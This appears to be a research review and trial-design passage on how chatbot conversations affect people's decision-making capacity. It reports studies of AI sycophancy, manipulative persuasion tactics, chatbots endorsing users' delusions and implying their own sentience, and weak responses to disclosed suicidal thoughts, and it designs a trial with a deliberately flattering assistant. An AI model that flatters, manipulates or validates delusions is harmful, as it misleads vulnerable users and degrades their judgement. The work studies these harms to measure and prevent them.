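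The results differed by subject. In finance, both versions of the AI strengthened and reversed beliefs more often than the cards did, and more people staked bonus money on their chosen investments. In public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. In health, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more beliefs than the cards did, but the other version strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did. The AI may look weak in health only because the health cards, which supposedly came from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

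The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy experiments. The AI used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% without that instruction, yet the two versions changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, and disparaging other people with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some could be due to chance.

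Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the AI may have done so well in finance because conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details. If so, participants' understanding may have improved in the same experiments where the AI changed the most minds. Asking participants to explain the two funds in their own words would have helped test this.

### Feeling sure and being right

People can greatly overestimate how well they understand a subject after using a chatbot to learn about it. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave each of 85 participants at European universities one of four chatbots to help them learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. One was a standard chatbot, and the other three encouraged more thought. Of those three, the first gave hints, the second had students compare alternative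 answers, and the third explained things in the voice of the student's future self.

Students who used the standard chatbot thought they understood a lot but learned the least. Students who got hints learned the most. The future-self explanations took more effort, but they brought students' perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding.

The study gives direct evidence about calibration and is also relevant to understanding. But it had only about 21 students per chatbot, and none worked without AI, so it can't show whether a standard chatbot makes people more overconfident than a textbook would.

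Other studies measure confidence alone. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared ways of warning people about the risks of health chatbots. All participants read the same conversations about five kinds of health task, then rated their trust in chatbots and their confidence in deciding when to rely on them.

Bean and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in answers that the researchers could mark right or wrong, so the data could show whether chatbot users were more overconfident than web searchers.

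### Persuasion that ratings miss

People may not rate an AI differently when it is swaying them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank the shares of three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. They chose companies for which any order was defensible and decided in advance which order the AI would argue for.

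For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their age, job and income. It used the same evidence and the same sequence of arguments for everyone. Independently of this tailoring, the researchers varied whether the AI matched its style to the participant's personality.

Personal arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's order. They made no detectable difference to how correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable people found the AI, so asking only for those opinions would have missed the effect. People who heard personal arguments did report feeling more influenced, which makes it worth asking about influence directly, as the loan interview does. Matching the AI's style to people's personalities did not reliably change their rankings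 or their ratings of the AI.

Rahman and colleagues can't tell whether anyone's decision got worse, because no ranking was correct. Personal arguments might improve reasoning. A good financial adviser would also discuss a client's age and income, and people score higher in capacity interviews when they connect the facts to their own lives. But this AI would have made a personal case for any of the six possible rankings, and a participant could repeat whichever case they heard and get full marks for reasoning in a capacity interview.

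Participants also explained their rankings in writing before and after the conversation. The researchers gave the AI the first explanation to respond to. Raters who didn't know which kind of AI each participant had talked to could score the reasoning in both explanations with little extra work.

### Many choices, few abilities

| Experiment | Compared with | Main change | Nearest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
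| Bean and colleagues | People's usual sources | Fewer named a relevant condition | Understanding |
| Aydin's trial | A doctor's explanation | Better grasp of risks | Understanding |
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | Chatbots that encouraged more thought | Less learning | Understanding |
| Cheng and colleagues | A less agreeable AI | More conviction of being right | Appreciation, loosely |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI | More inclined to ask the AI for advice; humility unchanged | Reasoning, loosely |
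| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Fewer found the rule | Reasoning |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Slanted cards | More changes of belief, mainly in finance and policy | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | The same AI without personal arguments | More changed their ranking | None |

These experiments mostly measured beliefs and choices, perhaps because a computer can score a slider or a ranking, while an explanation needs a trained rater. Even the data on choices reveal little about people's ability to express a choice, because researchers recorded what people chose but mostly did not check whether they would stand by it a week later.

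The evidence is strongest for understanding, but the results conflict. Aydin's patients learned more about their risks from an AI than from a doctor, while Bean's participants did worse with an AI than with their usual sources. The two studies used different models, tasks and comparisons, so it is too early to say which result is more typical. The evidence is weakest for appreciation. None of these experiments tested whether people with a real illness believed, after talking to a chatbot, that the risks of their illness applied to them.

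## Designing the experiment

A randomised trial could test whether people understand a risk they face less well after talking to an AI than after reading the same facts, but it couldn't use a decision like the man's about his tablets. If a flattering chatbot helped persuade people not to take an anticoagulant, some of them could have strokes, and Akbulut and colleagues rightly say that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment. An invented illness would be safe, but participants wouldn't face its risks themselves. The trial therefore needs a real decision in which a mistake would do little harm.

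### A choice about the participant's own money

Suppose the trial ends with six weekly check-ins. Each is a two-question survey due by midnight on Sunday, and participants choose one of two ways to be paid for them.

| | Flat plan | Streak plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for each check-in | £1.50 | £2 |
| Total if all six are on time | £9 | £12 |
| After one late check-in | 20p off that payment | Every later check-in pays 50p |

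Someone who is late only in week two earns £8.80 on the Flat plan and £6 on the Streak plan. The wrong choice costs a few pounds at most. Stakes in other studies are similar. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. The questions from the loan interview need only small changes, because both decisions depend on a penalty for lateness.

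Participants also learn how many people in the pilot sent at least one check-in late, say 40%. The interviewer can use this figure to test appreciation, like the stroke risk in the example of the man with the tablets.

During the interview, participants estimate their own chance of being late at least once, and the check-ins later show how realistic they were. Suppose people who used a flattering chatbot put it at 10% on average and people who read a page of facts put it at 30%, but 40% of each group turn out to be late. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally punctual beforehand, so the chatbot probably made its users less realistic about themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the Streak plan gives people more reason to be on time, and more people in one group may choose it.

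### Five sources of advice

Everyone first reads a page of facts about the two plans and says which one they favour. A computer then randomly assigns them to spend ten minutes with one of five sources:

- An ordinary assistant, which is a current chatbot with instructions that imitate a consumer product.
- A sycophantic assistant, which is the same chatbot with an added instruction to make users feel confident about the plan they already favour.
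- A balanced assistant, which is the same chatbot with an added instruction to set out both sides without agreeing or disagreeing.
- Static information, which is the page of facts again.
- Web search, with a search box that covers a small set of pages.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant and static information | Does talking to an everyday chatbot weaken people's abilities relative to reading the same facts? |
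| Ordinary assistant and web search | Would people do better with the source they would probably use otherwise? |
| Sycophantic and balanced assistants | Does flattery matter when both groups have a conversation? |
| Sycophantic and ordinary assistants | Would more flattery than people get now do more harm? |
| Balanced assistant and static information | Does conversation have an effect without flattery? |

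The assistants should differ in only one respect. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories by changing one feature at a time, such as halving the length of the AI's replies or presenting the exchange as a debate. Only an instruction to persuade without facts or arguments substantially reduced the effect. If the researchers had changed the length and the facts together, they couldn't have told which change mattered.

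The reading group is just as important. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the closest existing model for this trial, with 1,510 Americans and 30 tasks, most of them for small sums of real money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary assistant, a more sycophantic one or nobody, and made their choice. The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no conversation did. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than they were without a chat. Comparing only the two assistants would have shown the effect of extra sycophancy, but not that neither assistant made choices more extreme overall than no conversation did. The study measured choices and confidence, but not the four abilities.

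A conversation can also change beliefs more than a list of facts does. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, compared a debunking chat with a static list of what was known about two attacks on political figures. The chat lowered belief by about six points more than the list did, on a 100-point scale. But they had told the AI to change people's minds, a goal the balanced assistant doesn't have, so the chat and the list differed in purpose as well as format.

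### Giving everyone the same facts

Everyone reads the page before random assignment, and the interviewer reads it aloud before asking any questions, so that a low score doesn't just reflect missing information. The three assistants have the same page in their instructions.

The assistants will still choose which facts to stress, which is part of what the trial should test. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Because participants have encountered every fact twice outside the conversation, a difference in scores is more likely to come from how their source handled the facts than from which facts they received.

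Web search is hard to match to the other conditions because the two plans don't exist outside the study. A search for them would find nothing, and more general searches would turn up material that the other groups never saw. The researchers could instead create a dozen pages that contain the facts about the plans, mixed with general advice about deadlines. This is less realistic than the open web, so a team that cares most about everyday use might prefer a real product and accept some difference in content between groups.

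### The session, step by step

1. Participants give consent, answer a few questions about what they have agreed to and test their camera and microphone.
2. Half of them, chosen at random, take the loan interview as a pretest. The others watch a 20-minute film about something unrelated, so that both halves are equally tired.
3. Everyone reads the page of facts and names the plan they favour.
4. Everyone spends ten minutes with their source, which then closes.
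5. Participants choose a plan, and an interviewer who doesn't know their group asks about it by video call.
6. The researchers explain the study, correct any mistakes and let participants change plans.
7. The six weekly check-ins begin.

Conlon and Schwardmann gave users an editable first message describing the task and their leaning, so that the assistant had something to respond to. They also paid a small bonus for staying engaged and on topic. The conversations averaged only three minutes. Ten minutes is longer, but still short compared with the man's hour, so the trial could miss effects that take longer to build up.

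Online panels are convenient, but their participants are not typical of the public. In Conlon and Schwardmann's sample, 59% of people had a college degree, compared with 34% of American adults. Costello, Pennycook and Rand turned away people on mobile phones, which excluded 483 of the 2,082 people who started their second experiment. A trial about everyday chatbot use should let people use phones and set quotas for education. It should also balance the groups for how often people use AI, because Conlon and Schwardmann found that less frequent users benefited less from its advice.

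### Keeping the assistants to their roles

An assistant told to flatter people may not do so, so researchers should check what it says. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that could favour one choice or another in their tasks, and used a language model to record which ones the assistant raised in about 10,000 conversations. Human ratings of a random sample agreed well with the model's. The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning, and the sycophantic assistant 59 points more likely. For the two payment plans, a list of perhaps a dozen considerations would be enough. Researchers should also count false statements about the rules, since these would change the information users receive and not only how the assistant handles the conversation.

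Ibrahim and colleagues also asked participants how much their assistant had validated or challenged them. In this trial, that question should come after the interview, because asking it earlier might make people suspicious of advice they had just accepted.

The balanced assistant will probably flatter some people anyway. The main analysis should still keep everyone in their assigned group, because people who draw flattery out of a balanced assistant may differ from everyone else, and removing them would undo the random assignment. Researchers should also report how often each assistant failed to follow its instructions.

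An experiment that uses an "ordinary" assistant should also check that the assistant is typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that their ordinary assistant was about as sycophantic as the average model.

The company behind the chatbot may change or withdraw it during the trial. Several precautions help:

- Researchers can request a fixed, dated version of the model instead of using the public app.
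- They can send it the same opening messages every morning and look for changes in the replies.
- They can run all five groups at the same time, so that a change doesn't coincide with a change in who is taking part.
- They can randomly assign people to one of two models, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, so that the result doesn't depend on a single product.

If the model changes during the experiment, researchers should treat the participants tested before and after the change as separate phases. They can prevent such changes by downloading a model and running it themselves, but that model may differ from the ones most people use.

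*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) calls for researchers to report the model version, settings and prompts. A similar checklist for behavioural research, GUIDE-LLM, appears in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). Under GUIDE-LLM, researchers should provide separate entries when a study uses different models for different purposes, as this trial would if one model talked to participants and another scored their interviews.

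### People who drop out

If people who dislike hearing both sides stopped using the balanced assistant, those who remained would look more thoughtful than the people in the other groups, even if the assistant had changed nobody.

Dropout varies a lot between studies. In the four experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, between 3.5% and 5% of people left without providing a main outcome, and the rate differed between groups in two of them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) lost about 29% of its participants, apparently mostly for technical reasons, because they had to speak to the AI. The camera and microphone test therefore comes before random assignment, so that people whose microphones fail it can't make the groups unequal.

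When people drop out after assignment, researchers can calculate Lee bounds, which show how far uneven dropout could have distorted the result. Suppose 95% of readers finish but only 90% of people with the sycophantic assistant do. The researchers discard the top 5.3% of the readers' scores, so that the same share of each group remains, and compare the averages. Then they restore those scores, discard the bottom 5.3% and compare again. The true difference should lie between the two results, as long as the assistant caused some people to drop out and didn't keep in the study anyone who would otherwise have left.

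Even this much dropout matters, because each trimming moves the readers' average by about 0.11 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve. An apparent difference of 0.2 standard deviations could then be anything from 0.09 to 0.31, before allowing for chance.

### Fixing the main outcome in advance

Researchers could make each of the five comparisons above for each of the four abilities, which gives 20 tests. If no source had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. The tests aren't fully independent, so the real chance would be somewhat lower, but researchers could still easily find a false positive to report.

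They should therefore register one main result before the trial starts. The best choice is probably the difference in appreciation scores between the ordinary assistant and static information. The evidence on appreciation is the weakest, and this comparison comes closest to measuring how everyday chatbots affect people. The other scores and comparisons are secondary.

The choice of main outcome depends on the pilot. If a sham quiz that tells people they are exceptionally organised doesn't lower their appreciation scores, the questions probably can't detect the effect of an AI's flattery either, and understanding would be a safer main outcome. Self-ratings would be a poor fallback because many people may give themselves the top score. *Making a decision about trial participation* (Gillies, Elwyn and Cook, 2014) asked 136 patients to rate how well they had thought through a decision about joining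 a medical trial, and the median score was 20 out of 20.

### When the interview changes the result

A pretest makes a trial more precise, but it may also change the participants. Suppose a woman expects to repay a loan on time, and a pretest interviewer asks what would change her mind. She realises that she has missed several bills this year. When the assistant later tells her how organised she sounds, she is harder to flatter. The trial would find a small effect, but the effect could be larger among most chatbot users, who haven't just had a capacity interview.

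Giving every group the same pretest makes any general improvement equal across groups, but it can't remove an interaction, in which the pretest changes how strongly the conversation affects people. A four-group, or Solomon, design can detect such an interaction. Researchers randomly assign people to a source and, independently, to a pretest or no pretest. The scores below are invented averages for appreciation, out of 4.

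| | With pretest | Without pretest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Static information | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Effect of the assistant | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The pretest raised scores in both groups, but more so among the chatbot users. A trial that gave everyone the pretest would have shown less than half the effect on ordinary users.

The evidence that this happens in practice is thin. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, found ten suitable four-group studies of health education and similar programmes. Only one reported a clear interaction in behaviour. Among Norwegian students who had first completed an 80-question questionnaire, 70% of those trained in sex education later used condoms, compared with 51% of those without training. Among students who had not completed it, the figures were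 43% and 52%. The training therefore seemed to help only those who had completed the questionnaire. But one of these groups had only 49 people, and the interaction was no longer significant after a year. In another study, on cancer screening, the programme appeared to work better without a prior interview.

*Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) recommends the four-group design only when there are several warning signs of such bias. This trial has at least two, because the interview resembles the conversation in getting people to think about a decision, and it lasts twice as long. The design also works online, where *Awareness, Understanding and HIV Stigma in Response to Undetectable = Untransmittable Messages* used it to test two ways of wording a health message.

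The final interview can also prompt people to think, and every group has to take it, so participants choose their plan before it begins. *Recruitment interventions for trials involving adults lacking capacity to consent* (Shepherd, Wood and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in a study of relatives who decide whether a patient should join a trial. Asking relatives whether their decision reflects the patient's wishes may lead them to change it, even if they never received the decision aid being tested.

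### How many people

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. Let d be that difference in standard deviations. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, the number per group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If a baseline score correlates at r with the final score, adjusting for it multiplies this number by 1 − r². *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives both formulas. The results below are calculated from unrounded values and then rounded up.

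| Difference to detect | People per group, no baseline | People per group, baseline correlating at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 393 | 252 |
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 112 |
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 41 |

A difference of 0.2 is a sensible target, since the main effects found by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann were about that size. The correlation of 0.6 is more of a guess, based on patients' scores on different versions of Moye's interview. Healthy adults' scores vary less, so the correlation may be lower in the pilot.

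Because only half of the participants take the pretest, the reduction in sample size is smaller. With both halves combined, the trial needs about 307 people per group, or 308 so that each group divides evenly. Five groups need 1,540 people, so the trial should recruit about 1,715 if one in ten is likely to drop out. At 20 minutes per interview, interviewing the 1,540 who finish would take about 770 hours, including the pretests. A team that can't run a trial this large could keep only the ordinary assistant and static information groups, which would need 616 people.

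These figures assume one main comparison. If researchers gave three comparisons equal weight and divided the 5% significance level equally among them, the 393 people needed per group would rise to 524. An unreliable interview would also require more people, because scoring errors make a difference harder to detect. If its reliability were 0.8, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in people's true ability would take 491 per group without a baseline.

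The trial would be much worse at detecting whether the pretest changes the assistant's effect. With 308 people per group, the effect would have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations between people who took the pretest and people who didn't. A non-significant interaction would therefore be weak evidence that the pretest doesn't change the effect, and researchers should always report the result for people without a pretest separately.

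### Cheaper and stronger designs

In a crossover trial, each person uses every source, so researchers can compare each person's scores with one another. If two scores from the same person correlate at 0.6, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 157 people in total, instead of 786 if each person used only one source. Conlon and Schwardmann did something similar by giving each participant three or four decisions under each condition. This design works well for quick choices but less well for capacity interviews, because people learn from the first interview and may still be affected by the flattery during the second.

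In a randomised withdrawal experiment, researchers recruit people who already use a chatbot and ask a random half of them to stop for two weeks. Nobody receives extra flattery, and the participants are the regular users the question is about. But some would secretly keep using the chatbot, and the most dependent users might refuse to take part. Researchers can also provide the AI themselves and then take it away. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had worked with an AI then solved 78% of test problems without it, compared with 85% for people who had never had it.

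Several weeks of daily questions would capture real decisions made on both good and bad days. People will put up with a fairly long study. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 155 of 183 participants completed all 21 days. Cause and effect would be hard to separate, because people may turn to a chatbot on days when they are already tired or upset. Researchers could deal with this by randomly choosing the days on which they ask people to use one. Daily questions may also repeatedly remind people to think carefully, which is the same problem a pretest has.

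The best design for the money is probably a large online study that includes full interviews with a small subset of participants. Perhaps 2,000 people would answer the capacity questions in writing, and a clinician would interview 200 of them by video, chosen at random, with 100 from the group that used the ordinary assistant and 100 from the group that read static information. The interviews alone could detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, but their main purpose would be to check whether written answers reflect capacity equally well in both groups. For example, if people who used the assistant write more fluently than they can explain themselves aloud, the written scores would hide an impairment.

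### Consent to a conversation that may impair decisions

Participants in the trial agree to something that might make them worse at making decisions, including the decision whether to continue. Other researchers have faced stronger versions of this problem. *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction* describes giving ketamine to healthy volunteers to study how it affects their decisions. In trials of psychedelic drugs, participants may be unable to weigh information during a session. *The ethical use of therapeutic touch in psychedelic-assisted therapy* cites a proposal for longer discussions before participants consent, but says it is unclear how such trials handle participants who change their minds.

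A ten-minute chat about a few pounds is much milder, but the same approach makes sense. The researchers should tell participants beforehand that the conversation may affect their judgement, and get their agreement to a pause if they seem confused. Participants can leave at any point without giving a reason. The next day, when any brief effect has probably worn off, the researchers should ask whether participants still want their data in the study.

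*Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research* (David, Del Giovane et al., 2024) explains that in England and Wales, consent to research that doesn't test a treatment legally lapses if the participant loses the capacity to give it. An acute crisis might show that a participant had lost this capacity, but a low interview score wouldn't.

Telling participants that their assistant has instructions to flatter them could distort the results, because they may then discount what it tells them. The evidence on this is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an AI's intention to persuade made it less persuasive, but *Just the Facts* found that the same kind of disclosure made little difference. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people perceived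 the AI but not how much it influenced them.

Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, propose a compromise called authorised deception. Participants learn that the researchers will mislead some of them and that an ethics committee has approved this, but not what the deception is. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used this approach in its study of AI with hidden incentives. Here, the consent form could say that some assistants have instructions that the researchers will reveal only at the end. Miller and colleagues think that saying only that some information "may be inaccurate" is too weak. They cite an experiment in which a general warning about deception did not change people's reactions, though the warning didn't say that this particular study would deceive them.

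### Who takes part, and when to stop

Excluding everyone who might be vulnerable would leave out people who may be most at risk. Russell and colleagues point out that one in three patients with a hip fracture has a cognitive impairment, yet eight in ten hip fracture trials exclude such patients. A person with early dementia who can consent, with help if necessary, should be able to join.

A first trial should leave out people who can't consent. English law allows research with them only if it couldn't be done as effectively with people who can, and a first trial of healthy chatbot users clearly could be. Researchers should also leave out people who are currently psychotic, manic or suicidal, because a sycophantic assistant might encourage dangerous beliefs. The ketamine researchers went further and excluded anyone with a family history of psychosis. That seems excessive for a conversation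 about payment plans, though not for weeks of flattery about someone's private life. People with a past episode could still take part in the other four groups, provided the researchers analyse their data separately.

Before the trial begins, the researchers need to set stopping rules. A session ends if a participant objects, becomes distressed or mentions self-harm, and a trained person then contacts them. An independent monitor reads a sample of conversations each week. The monitor suspends the sycophantic assistant after any serious harm it may have caused, or if it repeatedly encourages people to do something dangerous.

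Stopping early because the results look convincing makes a false positive more likely. If researchers test at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%. They should either wait until the end to test or set a stricter threshold for the early test.

### Correcting what people came to believe

Participants shouldn't leave a study believing something because the researcher's chatbot flattered them. Akbulut and colleagues showed every participant a video and a written explanation, then made them pass a quiz on the material. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) required everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory to complete a structured correction before leaving.

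In this trial, the researchers would tell each participant which source they had, go over the payment rules again, and point out any flattery or errors in the participant's conversation. Participants could then choose a plan again, so nobody would lose money because of what an assistant told them. The consent form should mention that the researchers may reopen some decisions.

Correcting participants the same day means researchers can't measure how long an uncorrected effect would last. They could measure this by delaying the correction for two weeks, but participants would stay misled in the meantime. Same-day correction is the better choice for a first trial.

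Researchers also can't assume that the correction works. Miller and colleagues note that psychologists disagree about whether a debriefing fully reverses the effects of deception. Researchers can test this at the first weekly check-in by asking participants again how likely they are to be late. If those who used the sycophantic assistant are still more optimistic than the readers, the researchers should contact them again.

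## What chat logs can and cannot show

Suppose that one chatbot user in 1,000 develops a dangerous delusion. An experiment that gives 308 people a sycophantic assistant would have a 73% chance of including no such user (0.999³⁰⁸). If it did include one, that person's score would barely change the group's average. Short conversations and the exclusion of people who are psychotic or suicidal make severe cases even less likely to appear.

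Logs of real use include conversations that no ethics committee would let a researcher arrange, and they can cover much longer periods than experiments. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed their own or someone else's mental health. Among the reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months.

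### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small AI model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential to cause three kinds of distortion, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

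| Potential distortion | What could happen | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact |
| Value judgement | The AI's view of right and wrong replaces the user's | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI |
| Action | The user acts against their own values | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

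Reality distortion potential was the most common of the three at the severe level, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these conversations, the AI usually agreed too readily with something the user already believed rather than inventing a falsehood itself.

The model also checked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user saying they had acted on a false belief. It found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, people had typically sent a message the AI wrote for them and then regretted it. The model also checked conversations with only moderate potential for distortion, so the 0.048% is not a share of the 0.076%. The true figures could be higher, because many people act after closing the chat and never mention it.

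The overall rates average over large differences between topics. About 5% of conversations about health had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

These are also rates per conversation, not per person. If everyone had 500 conversations a year and the severe ones fell at random, about 32% of users would have at least one. If a few heavy users had nearly all the severe conversations, the share would be tiny. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they can't say which case is closer to the truth.

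### How well the AI classifier did

To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the distortions and four for conditions that might make them more likely, such as dependence on the AI. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of the 350 ratings exactly and was within one level of 96%.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". Confusing moderate with severe also counts as close agreement, although the published rates for severe cases depend on telling the two apart. Because there was only one human rater, nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

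Because severe conversations are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can also distort the results. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 conversations are severe, and the classifier finds 40 of them but wrongly flags 1 in 2,500 of the others, which adds 40 more. It would report a rate of 0.08%, close to the published figure, but half of its cases would be false alarms. A check on 50 conversations can't detect such a small error rate. The method could also undercount, since the small screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The rough size is still informative, because at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

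### Judging capacity from text

One of the seven scales, vulnerability, seems to measure capacity directly. Its summary describes moderate vulnerability as including "compromised decision-making capacity" and severe vulnerability as "severely compromised capacity". The model rated about 1 conversation in 300 as severe.

Judging by its detailed instructions, the scale mostly measures distress and circumstances. Thoughts of suicide, an active eating disorder or ongoing physical abuse make a case severe. Good support from family or friends lowers the rating, and being under 18 usually raises it by one level. These factors don't determine whether someone can make a particular decision. One example of moderate vulnerability is a terrified parent whose eight-year-old has just been diagnosed with leukaemia. The parent wants to know what to ask the doctors about treatment, which is a sensible way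 to prepare for a decision. The man who stopped his anticoagulant might be rated "none" if he was calm and well supported, even if flattery had convinced him that he couldn't have a stroke.

Better instructions would help, but an ordinary chat lacks much of the necessary evidence:

| Ability | What the man might type | What a rater still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "So it thins my blood." | Whether he knows the other facts, or is just repeating the AI's last reply |
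| Appreciation | "I'm too fit to have a stroke." | Whether he would still think so after a doctor explained his risk |
| Reasoning | "Give me reasons to stop." | Whether he has already weighed the reasons to carry on |
| Expressing a choice | "I'm stopping tomorrow." | Whether he will say the same tomorrow |

Even clinicians struggle to make simpler judgements from text. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read the reports that Morrin and colleagues collected and agreed 71% of the time on how clearly each one described delusions (kappa 0.52). The reports were brief, and full chat logs might have given the raters more evidence. But physicians often disagree even about recorded capacity interviews, in which patients answer questions meant to assess capacity. Researchers could reasonably use a model's rating of a chat to help choose whom to interview, but not as a measure of the user's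 capacity.

### Nineteen people with delusions

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller group in more detail. They obtained the logs of 19 people, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some had answered a survey seeking volunteers who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group, or through journalists who had investigated their stories.

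The team listed 28 things that a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as express suicidal thoughts or claim to be sentient. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every message for them. On a sample of 560 ratings, its agreement with the majority of three researchers was 0.57 on the kappa scale, while the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.61. The model was much less reliable on some of the 28 items. For example, the researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages it flagged as expressing violent thoughts.

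Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots told users that they or their ideas were very significant in 37.5% of replies, and implied that the chatbots themselves were sentient in 21.2%. Conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. When users disclosed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56% of cases. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model, so current chatbots may respond differently.

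These percentages don't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. The researchers recruited people who reported harm and left out logs with no sign of delusion, so all 19 users had delusions. One of the 19 died by suicide, but this doesn't indicate the risk to an average user, because nobody knows how many users these 19 represent.

### Delusion and appreciation

The standard American psychiatric manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Someone with such a belief can understand the relevant information but be unable to appreciate that it applies to them. If weeks of conversation had left the man with a delusion that he could control his heartbeat by willpower, a pharmacist's correction would probably not change his mind.

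Someone whose delusion has nothing to do with money might still choose sensibly between two loans. Nine of the users Moore and colleagues studied had pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. A person with that theory might be unable to appreciate the risk of leaving a job to work on it, yet appreciate the risks of an operation as well as anyone. A delusion in a log is therefore a good reason to assess someone's capacity for the decisions it affects, but it doesn't show that they lack capacity in general.

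It is hard to tell from a log whether a belief is fixed unless someone challenges it. Chatbots often encouraged these users' beliefs and sometimes dismissed contrary evidence.

People with delusions may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. In the reports Morrin and colleagues studied, about 22% of users' own accounts described a loss of insight, compared with 60% of accounts from relatives, friends and others. The gap may also reflect relatives reporting more severe cases. Either way, a study that relies on users to come forward will probably miss some of the people whose appreciation is most impaired.

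### Which came first

A person who becomes deluded while using a chatbot might have become deluded without it. People had delusions about radio and television long before AI, and someone who is becoming ill may seek out a chatbot that agrees with them. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who were more vulnerable had conversations with more potential for distortion, but the vulnerability could be a cause of those conversations, a result of them, or both.

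Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs to investigate this. Their model predicts whether a user's next message will be delusional:

log-odds = baseline + effect of the user's earlier delusional messages + effect of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages

One equation predicts the user's messages from earlier messages, whose effects fade over the following turns, and a similar equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Removing the chatbot's effect on the user made the model fit the logs significantly worse. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was the largest overall, so once it had endorsed a delusion,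 it tended to continue doing so.

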